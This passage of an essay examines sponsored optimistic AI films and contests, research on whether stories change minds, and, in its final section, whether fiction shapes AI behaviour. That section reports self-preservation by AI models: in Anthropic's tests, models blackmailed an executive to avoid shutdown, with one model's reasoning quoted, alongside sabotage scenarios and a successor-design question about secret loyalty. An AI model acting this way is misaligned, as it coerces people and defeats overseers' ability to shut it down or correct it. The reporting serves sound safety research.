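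According to Barnes in *Google wants Hollywood to stop being so afraid of technology*, the initiative had three aims by October 2026. Google wanted to influence how technology, especially its own, appears on screen, to try out new kinds of entertainment, and to get to know producers and actors. The article also ran in Spanish as Infobae's *Google ingresa en Hollywood con una misión* (2026).

The next releases from 100 Zeros are microdramas, phone series with very short episodes. They will start to appear on the Google TV app in December. In *Dateable*, a woman who films herself on an Android phone has 30 episodes to find love before she turns 30. Sentieri Selvaggi's *Google stringe nuovi accordi per i micro-drammi* lists others in development, including a drama about wealthy Californians and a comedy about a kidnapping. None of these sounds like a story about a good future with AI. 100 Zeros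 is better understood as a way for Google to get its phones, tools and staff into the entertainment business, with hopeful stories about AI as one part of it.

Google has invested about 30 times as much in film technology as the Future Vision XPRIZE offers in production funding. In June 2026 it put about $75 million into A24, an independent studio, as part of a research partnership with its DeepMind laboratory (Constantin, 2026, *Google invests $75 million in A24*).

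### The Future Vision XPRIZE

Diamandis's film contest, XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot*, opened on 9 March 2026 and closed on 15 August. It asked for a three-minute film or trailer and a written treatment of up to 12 pages, which together had to present a hopeful vision of "humanity's technology-enabled future". Entries didn't have to be about AI, although the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers*, says the prize is for films that portray AI "as the hero". One runner-up was called *Nobody Dies on Mars*.

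Most of the backers make or invest in technology. Google was the contest's creative technology partner, and the sponsors included the software company Salesforce and Cathie Wood's investment firm ARK Invest. The donors included Jed McCaleb, who made his money in cryptocurrency. Observer also names Ben Horowitz, who co-founded a venture capital firm with Marc Andreessen, the author of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*.

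XPRIZE (2026) announced four judges in August: the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson; Neal Stephenson of Project Hieroglyph; Rod Roddenberry, whose father created *Star Trek*; and Mira Lane, a vice president at Google. Roddenberry had also given money to the contest, so two of the four judges had ties to its backers.

The organisers encouraged entrants to use AI for anything except the script. Diamandis told Observer that the work was meant to have "human spirit and purpose in it". He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that he didn't want one AI to write a script and another to make the film with no person involved. The rule leaves people to decide what a film is about, but it must be hard to enforce, because a chatbot's draft that a person has tidied up looks much like any other script. Google suggested its own AI tool, Flow, for the pictures and sound, so the contest let it promote its film-making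 software as well as a friendlier picture of AI.

More than 2,500 people and teams entered. Diamandis had hoped for 5,000 or even 10,000, and he wanted to "flood" YouTube with their trailers. In an undated update, XPRIZE acknowledged complaints about the judging and the content of certain videos, and said it had removed videos that did not fit its values from its YouTube playlist. It said a partner was managing the reviews and XPRIZE would not be directly involved in judging until the final rounds. The update does not describe the videos or the complaints.

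Some entrants were ambitious about society. In *NUMINA*, Pinchbeck describes his own entry, set 600 years from now in a civilisation where AI is a shared public resource that no company or government owns. Like other writers of happy futures, he had to find conflict elsewhere, so he wrote about a stranded explorer who learns to rewrite history, making toys, species and whole worlds vanish from the records.

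The winner, announced in Los Angeles on 25 September, was *The Gifted*, by an independent film-maker who calls himself Jeff Synthesized. He directed, edited and scored the film himself with the help of AI. He gets $100,000 in cash and $2.5 million to produce a feature version. *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026) describes the larger sum as an equity investment, which normally gives the investor a share of the film. Google and Range will help develop the feature, and Republic Film will let fans invest in it too.

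The four runners-up received $100,000 each. That is five times the grand prize that *Merryville* won.

### A kind machine or a good town?

In *The Gifted*, an 11-year-old boy tries to rebuild his dead mother from her messages, voice and diary. *Sweetwater* also brings back a dead mother, making this the second Google-backed film in which AI comforts a grieving son. But here the result spreads beyond the family. *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026) describes something that emerges across the town's networks and "quietly cares for his entire community". An Albanian article based on Deadline's report, *Filmi i shkurtër i prodhuar me AI «The Gifted» fiton garën inauguruese*, adds that what wakes up only asks and never gives orders.

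The plot shares a lot with *Terminator 2*. In both films a machine wakes up and gains influence over the people around it, but the new film gives the machine a different motive. A system that cares about a town can still be wrong about what the town needs, and people then have to be able to correct it.

The published descriptions cover the machine's behavior in far more detail than how the town works. Suppose the machine learns from an old man's messages that he has stopped taking his heart pills. His daughter would want to know, and he would want it kept private. The machine can't work out which of them to disappoint just by being kind. A town with a good way of living with AI would have a rule about this, some people who voted against it, and somebody to complain to when the machine broke it. It would also have an answer for residents who don't want a machine reading their messages at all.

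The story also raises the problem of dependence. Before the machine arrived, a neighbour may have knocked on the old man's door every morning. Now she has no need to, and after a year or two she hardly knows him. If a storm takes the network down, nobody remembers to knock. The boy could also come to rely on the machine, since talking to a copy of his mother gives him less reason to learn to live without her.

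A machine that "only asks" might avoid some of this. It could ask the neighbour whether she had seen the old man lately and leave the visit to her, a little like the chatbot in the Turkish school trial that gave students hints. The feature film will have room to explore this that a three-minute trailer lacks.

There is little evidence yet of how audiences will respond. *The Gifted* also won a $50,000 prize decided entirely by public vote, so some viewers liked it a lot, though people who vote in a contest for optimistic films are not a typical audience. The early coverage mostly repeats the announcement and the unusual fact that one person made the film with AI. Many people in Hollywood fear losing their jobs to this kind of production, so how he made the film may cause more argument there than its story.

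### A film that Amazon dropped

Technology companies can also affect what reaches the screen by not releasing a film. In June 2026 Amazon MGM Studios dropped *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's nearly finished drama about the five days in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired and then rehired Sam Altman. Knapp (2026) notes in *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino’s Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie* that Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI a few months earlier.

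Paul reports in *Reel Trouble* that Amazon said a different distributor would serve the film better and that it was helping to find one. Cheng and Loving (2026) note in *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic* that the company gave no reason for the decision and that Hollywood was bound to be suspicious. The timing looks bad, but studios drop films for many reasons, and nobody has shown that Amazon dropped this one because of the investment. Other studios were already watching the film in June, so Amazon's decision might only delay it.

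*Artificial* is about the people who run an AI company rather than killer robots. The usual pictures of robots leave these people out. Barnes lists other recent gloomy films and series about technology, including AMC's *The Audacity*, and says they portray the people behind the technology as greedy and reckless. A story about a hologram that comforts a grieving man doesn't answer that criticism. To answer it, a studio would need a story about an executive who gives up power or money she could have kept.

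### Two essays by company leaders

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He explained in the essay that he had mostly avoided writing about the benefits of AI, partly because an AI company that does so can sound like a propagandist. He went ahead because he thought people needed something to hope for as well as warnings about dangers.

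Amodei is most concrete about medicine. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of many AI systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners. He estimates that they could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and lists what might follow, including the end of most cancers and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. He also explains what would slow them down, such as experiments on living things that can't be sped up. A biologist can check this reasoning and disagree with it, which makes it much more useful than a promise of "better healthcare", but Amodei never describes an ordinary day in one person's life.

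He wrote about power mostly in terms of countries. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, so he wanted democracies to stay ahead, limit their rivals' access to advanced chips, and share the benefits with countries that joined them. He suggested that AI could make courts fairer and public services better. He didn't explain what would make a government use AI that way once it no longer needed its citizens' work, which is Kulveit and colleagues' main worry.

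Amodei says he is unsure what will happen to work. He expects people to stay useful for a while but thinks today's economy will eventually stop making sense. He mentions a universal basic income as perhaps a small part of the answer. He thinks people will still enjoy spending years on a difficult project that an AI could do better, which makes skill a source of satisfaction, like a hobby. His essay leaves out the more practical reason for keeping skills, which is that people may need them if the AI fails.

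He has since written much more about the dangers. In May 2025 he warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long companion essay on risk. One of the risks he describes is close to enfeeblement. People might let an AI tell them what to do and say all day, and end up with pleasant lives but no freedom or pride in what they had done.

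Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) is much shorter and tries to reassure readers that the most important things will stay the same. He thinks a rapid takeoff has already begun, but expects people in the 2030s to go on loving their families, playing games and swimming in lakes. The picture is pleasant, but society changes about as little in it as in the good futures that students described in Budapest.

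Altman accepts that whole classes of jobs will disappear. He says a much richer world could consider new policies, but doesn't propose any. He isn't very worried about what people will do instead, and suggests that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs weren't real work either. He wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in one person, company or country. This is a good principle, but he doesn't explain how to achieve it, and any mechanism for doing so would have to restrain OpenAI, among other companies.

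A month later, at a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he was more specific about what could go wrong. He said that some young people who used his company's chatbot, ChatGPT, felt unable to make any decision without telling it everything, and that this felt bad to him. He also gave a fair summary of enfeeblement, describing a danger in which AI systems never turn against anyone but become so much a part of society, and so hard to understand, that people simply follow their advice.

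### Who gains from optimism

The people and companies behind most of these stories make money if the public accepts AI, which is why critics call the stories marketing. Gizmodo presented 100 Zeros as a source of propaganda for an industry that many people had come to dislike. SiliconANGLE's *Google is getting into the filmmaking business* (2025) called it "essentially a marketing effort". Pinchbeck used almost the same words about the Future Vision XPRIZE while competing in it. He entered anyway because he had often failed to get his work funded and couldn't resist the new tools.

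His case shows how money can change which stories exist without anyone interfering in a script. A screenwriter may have two half-finished films about AI, one bleak and one hopeful. If only the hopeful one could win $2.5 million, she will probably finish that one first.

Google replies that the existing stories are the misleading ones. Jonathan Zepp, who oversees entertainment content and platforms at the company, told Barnes that films often aim to send a message about technology that may be a little misinformed, and that everyone has an interest in accurate and authentic stories. But accurate stories won't always favour Google. An accurate film about AI in 2026 could follow the agents that broke into Hugging Face, or a doctor who finds fewer growths when the software is off.

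The films themselves are a better defence of Google. *Lucid* doesn't sound like an advertisement, and the call for stories about ethical dilemmas leaves room for unhappy endings. The Future Vision XPRIZE is easier to criticise because it accepted only hopeful visions. But the worldbuilding contest run by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls on AI, also ruled out dystopias, so excluding them doesn't prove that a company is protecting its sales. The two contests differed more in how much entrants had to explain. The institute made teams answer detailed questions about how their world worked, while XPRIZE asked for three minutes of film and a treatment.

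Safety groups that exist to prevent a catastrophe get more attention, donations and influence when people are afraid of one. The Future of Life Institute, which made *Slaughterbots* and gave a prize to *Writing Doom*, is one such group. Staff at these groups would find it hard to announce that the danger had turned out to be small, because their careers depend on the risk being real. Most of them also sincerely believe that it is.

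Advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute still have a weaker financial incentive than Google. If a hospital manager watches a hopeful film and buys AI software, an AI company may earn money from the sale, and more if the hospital's doctors come to depend on the software. If she watches *Writing Doom* and decides to wait, the Future of Life Institute earns nothing, though it may gain a supporter. AI companies also have much more money to spend, so their stories can reach more people even if both sides are equally biased.

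A conflict of interest is a reason to check what a story leaves out, but it doesn't make the story false. Medical journals make researchers say who paid for a drug trial, and a film could similarly name its funders in its opening titles. Google and XPRIZE could also publish their contracts with film-makers, so people could see whether a sponsor can demand changes to a script.

The most convincing evidence of independence would be a sponsored film in which people decide to use AI less and are better off for it. Google's rules for AI on Screen don't exclude such a film. A film about the clinic that switches its software off for two days a year would even have qualified for the Future Vision XPRIZE, since the setting is hopeful and the clinic uses AI the rest of the year.

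## Whether hopeful stories change minds

Suppose a studio made the film about the clinic that switches its software off for two days a year. A woman who sees it might leave the cinema in a better mood, or with a more favourable view of AI. She might now be able to explain how a hospital could use AI without its doctors losing their skills. She might also write to her own hospital and ask when it last tested its doctors.

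None of these effects guarantees the others. She could come home cheerful and well disposed towards AI without noticing how the clinic works. That result would please a company that sells hospital software, but not Vicsek and Pinter, who want people to be able to describe a better society and argue for it. Most of the relevant experiments measure opinions, a few measure action, and hardly any measure how much of a good future people can describe.

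### How a story might persuade

Psychologists often explain fiction's influence by transportation, the state of being lost in a book or film. In this state, according to *How Does Fiction Reading Influence Empathy?*, readers give the story their full attention and lose track of time. Transported readers are more likely to change, partly because they become emotionally involved and identify with the characters. Transportation and identification usually go together, but a viewer can be gripped by a murder mystery without caring about anyone in it.

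To lead to action, a story probably also has to make viewers feel that people like them can do something. Researchers call the group version of this collective efficacy, the belief that people can solve a problem by acting together. *The Gifted* may be weak in this respect because its kind machine emerges by itself from a town's networks, which leaves even a viewer who loves the film with nothing to do. The clinic film would at least give viewers a letter to write.

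A futuristic setting may also reduce a story's influence. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes experiments by Rapp and colleagues in which people used information from fantastical stories to answer questions about the real world, but used information from ordinary stories more. This slightly favours stories about a hospital next year over stories set in 2045.

### Films with likeable robots

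Riek, Adams and Robinson, in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. Those who had seen more of them, particularly *WALL-E*, *Moon* and *Bicentennial Man*, had warmer attitudes towards robots. Penn State reported a similar pattern among 379 people aged 60 to 86, who felt more positive about robots if they sympathised with the ones they remembered from films. But people who already like robots may choose films about them and remember the nicest robots. A viewer could also come away from *WALL-E* fond of its hero but miss its warning about enfeeblement.

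Appel and his co-authors avoided self-selection by randomly assigning participants to one of two films. Twenty-nine people watched *Robot and Frank* (2012), about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot, and 27 watched a comedy about a man who claims to have built a time machine. *Robot and Frank* gave viewers a clearer understanding of robots, which was linked to more willingness to buy or use one. The pattern was still there two weeks later.

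This is the nearest thing to a test of a hopeful AI film, but a study with groups this small can reliably detect only large effects, and the participants were mostly women of about 21. The result is also a chain of statistical links, which is weaker evidence than a plain difference in willingness between the two audiences. *Robot and Frank* makes one robot appealing, but it doesn't depict a good society with AI. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing what people could imagine, or what they did, after watching or reading a story about such a society.

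### Good news about AI

Experiments with news are more common, though they test information more than storytelling. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), a single hopeful sentence made almost no difference to support for developing AI. Support was 59 per cent among people who read it, 58 per cent among those who read no message, and 55 per cent among those who read a sentence about danger.

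Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, used longer texts. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news about AI saving energy in buildings, bad news about how much electricity AI uses, or nothing. The table shows how far each group's answers differed from those of people who read nothing, on scales from −100 to 100.

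| What people rated | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |

The good news greatly changed people's opinions of its own subject. It didn't improve their opinions of AI's effect on humanity, though the bad news worsened them. Bad news may affect opinions beyond its own subject more than good news does, but Brodeur and colleagues offer a more mundane explanation, which is that their good news was about buildings and their bad news was about AI in general.

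The good news also made people keener on AI-enabled thermostats, fridges and washing machines, and more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. The researchers conclude that "optimism sells". A film sponsor with products to sell could be satisfied with this effect even if viewers learned nothing about a good future.

A German experiment suggests that good news may work by reducing fear. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 people an article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version emphasised progress and the other risk. Readers of the progress version trusted the chatbot more, by 0.43 on a seven-point scale, when the article described the chatbot plainly. When the article also called it warm and empathetic, or precise and objective, the difference almost disappeared.

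In a second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or worrying article about AI and then used a chatbot. The article no longer had a reliable direct effect on their trust. The hopeful version left readers less afraid, which was linked to a very small gain in trust. Readers' hope explained none of the difference in trust in either experiment. Since nobody read a neutral article, the results can't show whether good news raised trust or bad news lowered it. Hou and colleagues' study was also limited, because it tested articles about danger but no hopeful ones.

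### Letters from 2050

Climate researchers have gone further in testing whether a vivid future leads to action. For *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed American parents a good and a bad version of 2050. Some read a factual report, some read AI-written letters from a stranger living in 2050, and some read letters that appeared to come from their own child. The parents then rated a package of climate policies and chose whether to keep a 50-cent bonus or give it to a tree-planting charity.

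The letters made parents feel more for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for the policies or their donations. Estimated support hardly changed, and the share who donated was 3 to 4 percentage points higher among letter readers, a difference small enough to be chance. Having the child's name on the letter made no difference either. In an exploratory analysis, the letters made the good climate future seem less likely, which is worrying for anyone who wants to describe a good 2045 in detail.

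The experiment had a large sample, but its groups may not have been comparable. Nearly a third of the eligible parents didn't read both futures, and the researchers excluded them, as planned. That left 659 people in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If impatient parents were more likely to give up on the letters, the letter groups ended up with fewer of them. The experiment also tested letters against reports. It didn't compare hope with fear, because all three groups read about both futures.

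People may be more affected by a future they help to write. Powdthavee and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who wrote a letter to their future child gave more to environmental causes. They also cite a 63-country study in which writing to future generations was among the best ways to increase support for climate policy. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports a newer version of the idea, in which some participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies, while others read a ready-made vignette or wrote about something unrelated.

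The co-written stories made distant risks feel closer on both subjects tested, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with the vignette, enough to move an average person to about the 64th percentile. But making a risk feel closer does not necessarily change what people want done about it. The stories shifted policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations for protecting satellites from cyber attack but by only 0.16 for funding science, and the effect on science funding was not statistically significant compared with unrelated writing.

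The climate experiment is an imperfect guide to AI. People who want to limit climate change broadly agree that they want less warming, but people who want a good future with AI disagree about whether it contains more AI or less. The letters in the experiment also drew on a simulator that links policies to temperatures, and nobody has a comparable simulator for AI. Hope about the climate tends to encourage people to build the solution, while hope about AI could make one person want to build AI faster and another want to slow down and protect what she hopes for.

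### The Star Trek argument

Advocates of optimistic fiction often point to inventors rather than average viewers. Creativity Squared's *Rewriting Our A.I. Future* claims that Motorola's engineers based the first flip phone on the communicators in *Star Trek*. It also says that Arthur C. Clarke proposed communications satellites almost two decades before the first launch, and that Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* described meeting online through avatars more than twenty years before the first Oculus headsets went on sale.

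Only the first of these is a good example of optimistic fiction. Clarke made his proposal in a magazine article, not a story. *Snow Crash* is set in an America broken up into territories run by companies and gangsters, so if it inspired engineers, it did so without offering a future most people would want. Appel and colleagues mention better-documented cases, including early aviation pioneers inspired by stories of space travel and virtual reality researchers who took questions from cyberpunk, a generally bleak kind of science fiction. They still find "much anecdotal, but little empirical evidence" that science fiction causes innovation.

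The anecdotes show that a story can give an engineer an idea, a design or a reason to enter the field, but they can't show whether someone would have made a folding phone without *Star Trek*, or how often such inspiration leads to a successful invention. People collect these examples by starting with a successful invention and looking for something similar in old fiction. This method probably misses engineers who tried and failed to build something from a story, such as the transporter in *Star Trek*.

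A fairer test would start by listing every device in the original series. A historian could then count how many now exist and check whether their developers mentioned the programme before they had a product to publicise. She would also need to know how many engineers who never watched it were working on the same devices.

Even from a good result, we would learn more about gadgets than about societies. *Star Trek* also shows a world that has ended poverty, which no company has achieved. A firm can decide on its own to make a phone, but a new way of sharing wealth needs the consent of millions of people, including some who would lose by it. The students in Budapest couldn't describe a future with that kind of social change.

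### Hope and complacency

Safety campaigners might reasonably worry that a public won over by hopeful stories about AI will stop asking for safeguards. Brodeur and colleagues provide the closest evidence. They state in their abstract that good news lowered support for regulation, but the overall fall of 4.2 points was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. When the news came from a journalist rather than a scientist, the fall was 6 points and was significant. This is weak evidence that the worry is justified.

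A story can be hopeful without being reassuring. The good news in this experiment praised AI but did not mention any rule that made the good result possible. In the clinic film, doctors keep their skills because a law requires them to practise, so a viewer who wants that future has a reason to support the law. She would have no such reason if a generous software company gave the clinic everything it needed. Researchers could easily make both versions of the film and compare them.

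The same comparison would test one of the better arguments for hopeful stories, that people who have to accept limits on AI need to know what the limits protect. A voter who hears only that a new rule will make hospital software slower and more expensive will probably oppose it. If she has seen what happens to doctors who keep practising, she might think the rule is worthwhile. This sounds right, but nobody seems to have tested whether a picture of a good future makes people more willing to accept limits on AI.

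### Whose future people are hoping for

An attractive future can also obscure the people it serves. Creativity Squared quotes the columnist Ezra Klein, who called Silicon Valley's vision "reactionary futurism" and warned that treating human welfare as an afterthought would turn people against growth. A poll by a think tank, the Institute for Family Studies, gives him some support. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that Americans respond better to claims about AI's technical and scientific uses than to the idea that advancing AI is a duty of civilisation. Only 18 per cent disagreed with a statement that faster science would bring enormous gains.

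People readily agree on a promise when they aren't told who would lose out. Most people would like faster cures, but they might disagree about whether a company should own the cures, or whether their own medical records should be used to find them. The usual remedy is to have different people write many futures, and Creativity Squared wants communities to create their own. That helps only if audiences see more than one of them. A studio with $2.5 million makes a single film, so its writers would have to put the disagreement into the story, for example through a patient who is worse off under a clinic's new rules and has good reasons to complain.

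### *WarGames* and the case for warnings

People who think frightening stories work like to cite *WarGames*, the film about a teenager who breaks into a military computer. President Reagan saw it in June 1983, and in September 1984, after questioning his military leaders, he signed a directive on the security of government computers.

That order of events makes some influence plausible, but experts already understood the risk. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned about such break-ins since the 1960s, and he talked to the film's writers while they were preparing the script. The film brought the warning to a president who could act on it. Nobody knows whether the directive would have come anyway, and the story has the same selection problem as the flip phone, because people don't repeat anecdotes about films that a president watched without acting on them.

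*WarGames* also described a specific weakness, computers that outsiders could reach by telephone, and officials knew how to start fixing it. *The Terminator* gives officials much less to investigate. The historian Jill Lepore, whom Creativity Squared also quotes, complains that dystopia has become "a fiction of submission" that doesn't encourage anyone to make a better future. Her complaint applies to only some frightening stories, and it would apply equally to a hopeful story that gave people nothing to do.

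The *WarGames* case also shows that experiments could miss a story's most important effect. If the film changed policy, it did so through one viewer, Ronald Reagan, so a survey of a thousand ordinary cinema-goers could have found no effect at all.

### How to evaluate a contest or a film

A funder could find out fairly cheaply whether a film like *Merryville* does what its supporters hope. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of five groups:

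- a film about a good town in which residents made the rules that keep it good;
- the same film, except that a kind company or machine provides everything;
- a film about the same town and the same technology, in which things go badly;
- a factual article about the town's institutions;
- a film of the same length about something else.

Comparing the story with the article would show whether the story has any effect beyond that of the information in it. The unrelated film would show what people think without the story or the information, which Silva Luna and colleagues' design couldn't. For the version that goes badly, researchers could borrow a method from *Positive narrativity enhances sense of agency toward a VR avatar*. Its participants heard about a golem, an artificial creature, that either protected a village from bandits or attacked the villagers. The golem had the same strength and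 temperament in both versions. If the technology were also the same in both versions of the new story, any difference between their effects would come from how the story turned out.

As a rule of thumb, an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups if each contains about 16/*d*² people. Detecting a modest effect of 0.2 therefore takes about 400 people in each group, or 2,000 in an experiment with five groups. Appel and colleagues had about 28 people in each group, so they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.75 or larger.

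| Outcome | What researchers would ask or observe | When |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Ratings of hope and fear | Straight afterwards |
| View of AI | Trust in AI, expected benefits and harms, and support for particular rules | Straight afterwards and three months later |
| Picture of a good future | A written account of an ordinary day in 2045 | Straight afterwards and three months later |
| Action | Whether people give part of a real bonus to a relevant cause, attend a local meeting or write to a hospital | Over the three months |

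Readers who don't know which film each person saw would score the written accounts. They would count the institutions, the disagreements and the steps leading from the present to the future described. They should also check for copying. *Instant Futures* sorted 88 students' stories about bad futures by the science fiction they resembled, with *WALL-E* as one category. If most viewers of *Merryville* just described Merryville, the film would have given them one template, which is better than none but far short of being able to imagine a future of their own.

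The question about action should include a measure of collective efficacy. The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) lists it among the possible outcomes of experiments on 7,867 Americans, which compared messages about bias in AI with no message. To avoid the problem with the climate letters, researchers should also count everyone assigned to a film, including those who stopped watching.

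A worldbuilding contest needs a different evaluation, because its largest effect may be on the people who enter. An organiser with 400 applicants for a course or workshop could admit 200 by lottery and question all 400 a year later. If the people admitted could describe better futures than those not admitted, or had done more to bring them about, the course would be the most likely reason.

Neither design would detect an effect on a single powerful viewer like Reagan. To look for one, organisers could publish a list of the policies they hope to influence and the officials they hope to reach before a film or contest comes out. Five years later, an outsider could check every entry, including the officials who never saw the film and the policies that did not change.

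## How stories about AI can shape the behaviour of AI systems

Stories about AI might also affect AI systems directly. Companies train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, on enormous amounts of text. That text includes plot summaries of *The Terminator*, jokes about Skynet and research papers on how AI could escape control. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the worry that models trained on depictions of misbehaving AI will misbehave themselves, which it calls self-fulfilling misalignment. If this happens, frightening stories could do harm and hopeful ones could do good even if they had no effect on people.

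### How a test can become a thriller

A developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text. After "the detective opened the drawer and found a", a model trained on thousands of detective stories assigns a higher probability to "gun" than to "cucumber". This stage, called pretraining, produces a system that can continue a recipe, a love letter or a murder mystery. In post-training, the developer trains it to answer as one particular character, a helpful assistant.

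In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 leading AI models in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), an AI system reads a company's email and finds that an executive is about to shut the system down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so as often, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in about 80 per cent.

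These rates come from tests in which the models had no ethical way to achieve their goals. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers designed the tests this way deliberately, and that the models preferred ethical options when they had them. At the time, the company knew of no case of this behaviour outside a test.

Anyone who reads thrillers can guess that the machine will use the affair for blackmail to avoid being shut down. The affair has nothing to do with the company's business, so it must be in the scenario for somebody to use. A model trained to continue text could produce the same ending because similar openings led there in its training text. It wouldn't have to fear being shut down to do so.

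Post-training should have prevented this, but Anthropic had used almost only chats to train its Claude 4 models to behave well, and that training included no practice with tools such as an email account. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on its pretraining and treated the test as "the beginning of a dramatic story".

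In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. The model may have learned to associate good behaviour with a character called Claude, and so played a different character when given another name. But it also misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

### Training on stories about good machines

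Kutasov and colleagues then had an AI system write stories about fictional AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the principles Anthropic wants Claude to act on. They trained experimental models on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of these stories. The models misbehaved significantly less in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail.

A later set of about 12,000 stories gave the characters' reasons and inner lives as well as their actions. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, in which an AI sets a boundary or stays calm under criticism. Adding these stories to documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for the public, describes this as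 a reduction of "more than a factor of three".

Other training worked at least as well. The table shows how often models took the harmful action before and after different kinds of extra training. The first three rows are averages across blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime, while the last row covers only blackmail.

| What the extra training contained | Before | After |
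|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 22% | 3% |
| Advice to people who face an ethical dilemma | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about the constitution, with stories | 65% | 19% |

The advice was remarkably effective for a dataset of only 3 million tokens, although the different starting points rule out an exact comparison. The first two rows suggest that explaining why an action is wrong matters more than showing an AI avoiding it. Both stories and well-written answers to worried users can provide that explanation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also used documents that discuss a model's principles to substantially reduce this kind of misbehaviour.

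Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The Next Web's explanation, that a new set of stories caused this, is too simple. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test itself, and it began using the newer methods in released models with Opus 4.5, alongside other changes. The 96 per cent and 65 per cent figures also come from different models, so the results don't show that stories cut blackmail from 96 per cent to zero.

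A perfect score on one test is also limited evidence of safety, as Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in 2026, after Haiku 4.5 had stopped blackmailing Kyle Johnson in that test.

### Whether science fiction was the cause

Anthropic wrote in a post on X that it believed the source of Claude's blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The technical account is slightly more cautious, saying that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

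The researchers measured what happened when they changed the training or the name, but not where the behaviour came from. Even if new training corrects a system's behaviour, that doesn't show that the system learned the behaviour from stories about AI.

Claude could have learned blackmail from novels, court reports and news stories about people blackmailing one another, or it could have worked it out for itself. Kutasov and colleagues quote a typical piece of reasoning from a model that chose blackmail. It wrote that its assigned goal was to serve American interests, that being decommissioned would stop it from doing so, and that using the affair was the most effective way to avoid being shut down. This sounds more like the assistant that locked its owner out of her calendar than a film villain. A model that was good at planning might choose blackmail without any evil machines in its training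 text, though a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what produced its answer.

The technical account attributes the behaviour mainly to a gap in Anthropic's own safety training, which the headlines about evil AI stories left out. Explaining the behaviour by science fiction is convenient for the company because it shifts some of the blame to novelists.

### Varying what goes into pretraining

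A more direct test is to train models on different amounts of text about AI and compare them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. These models are small and much less capable than the best available. Training for each began with 500 billion tokens of web text and another 50 billion of mostly higher-quality text.

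One model was trained on the ordinary text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent AI-written documents, which described AIs behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents included news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots.

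The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one harmful answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it follow the developers' goals or be secretly loyal to the AI's own. The added documents covered situations from the questions drawn from articles, but not from those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful answer. The last column gives the result after ordinary post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

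| Text about AI in training | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra text about bad AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra text about good AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

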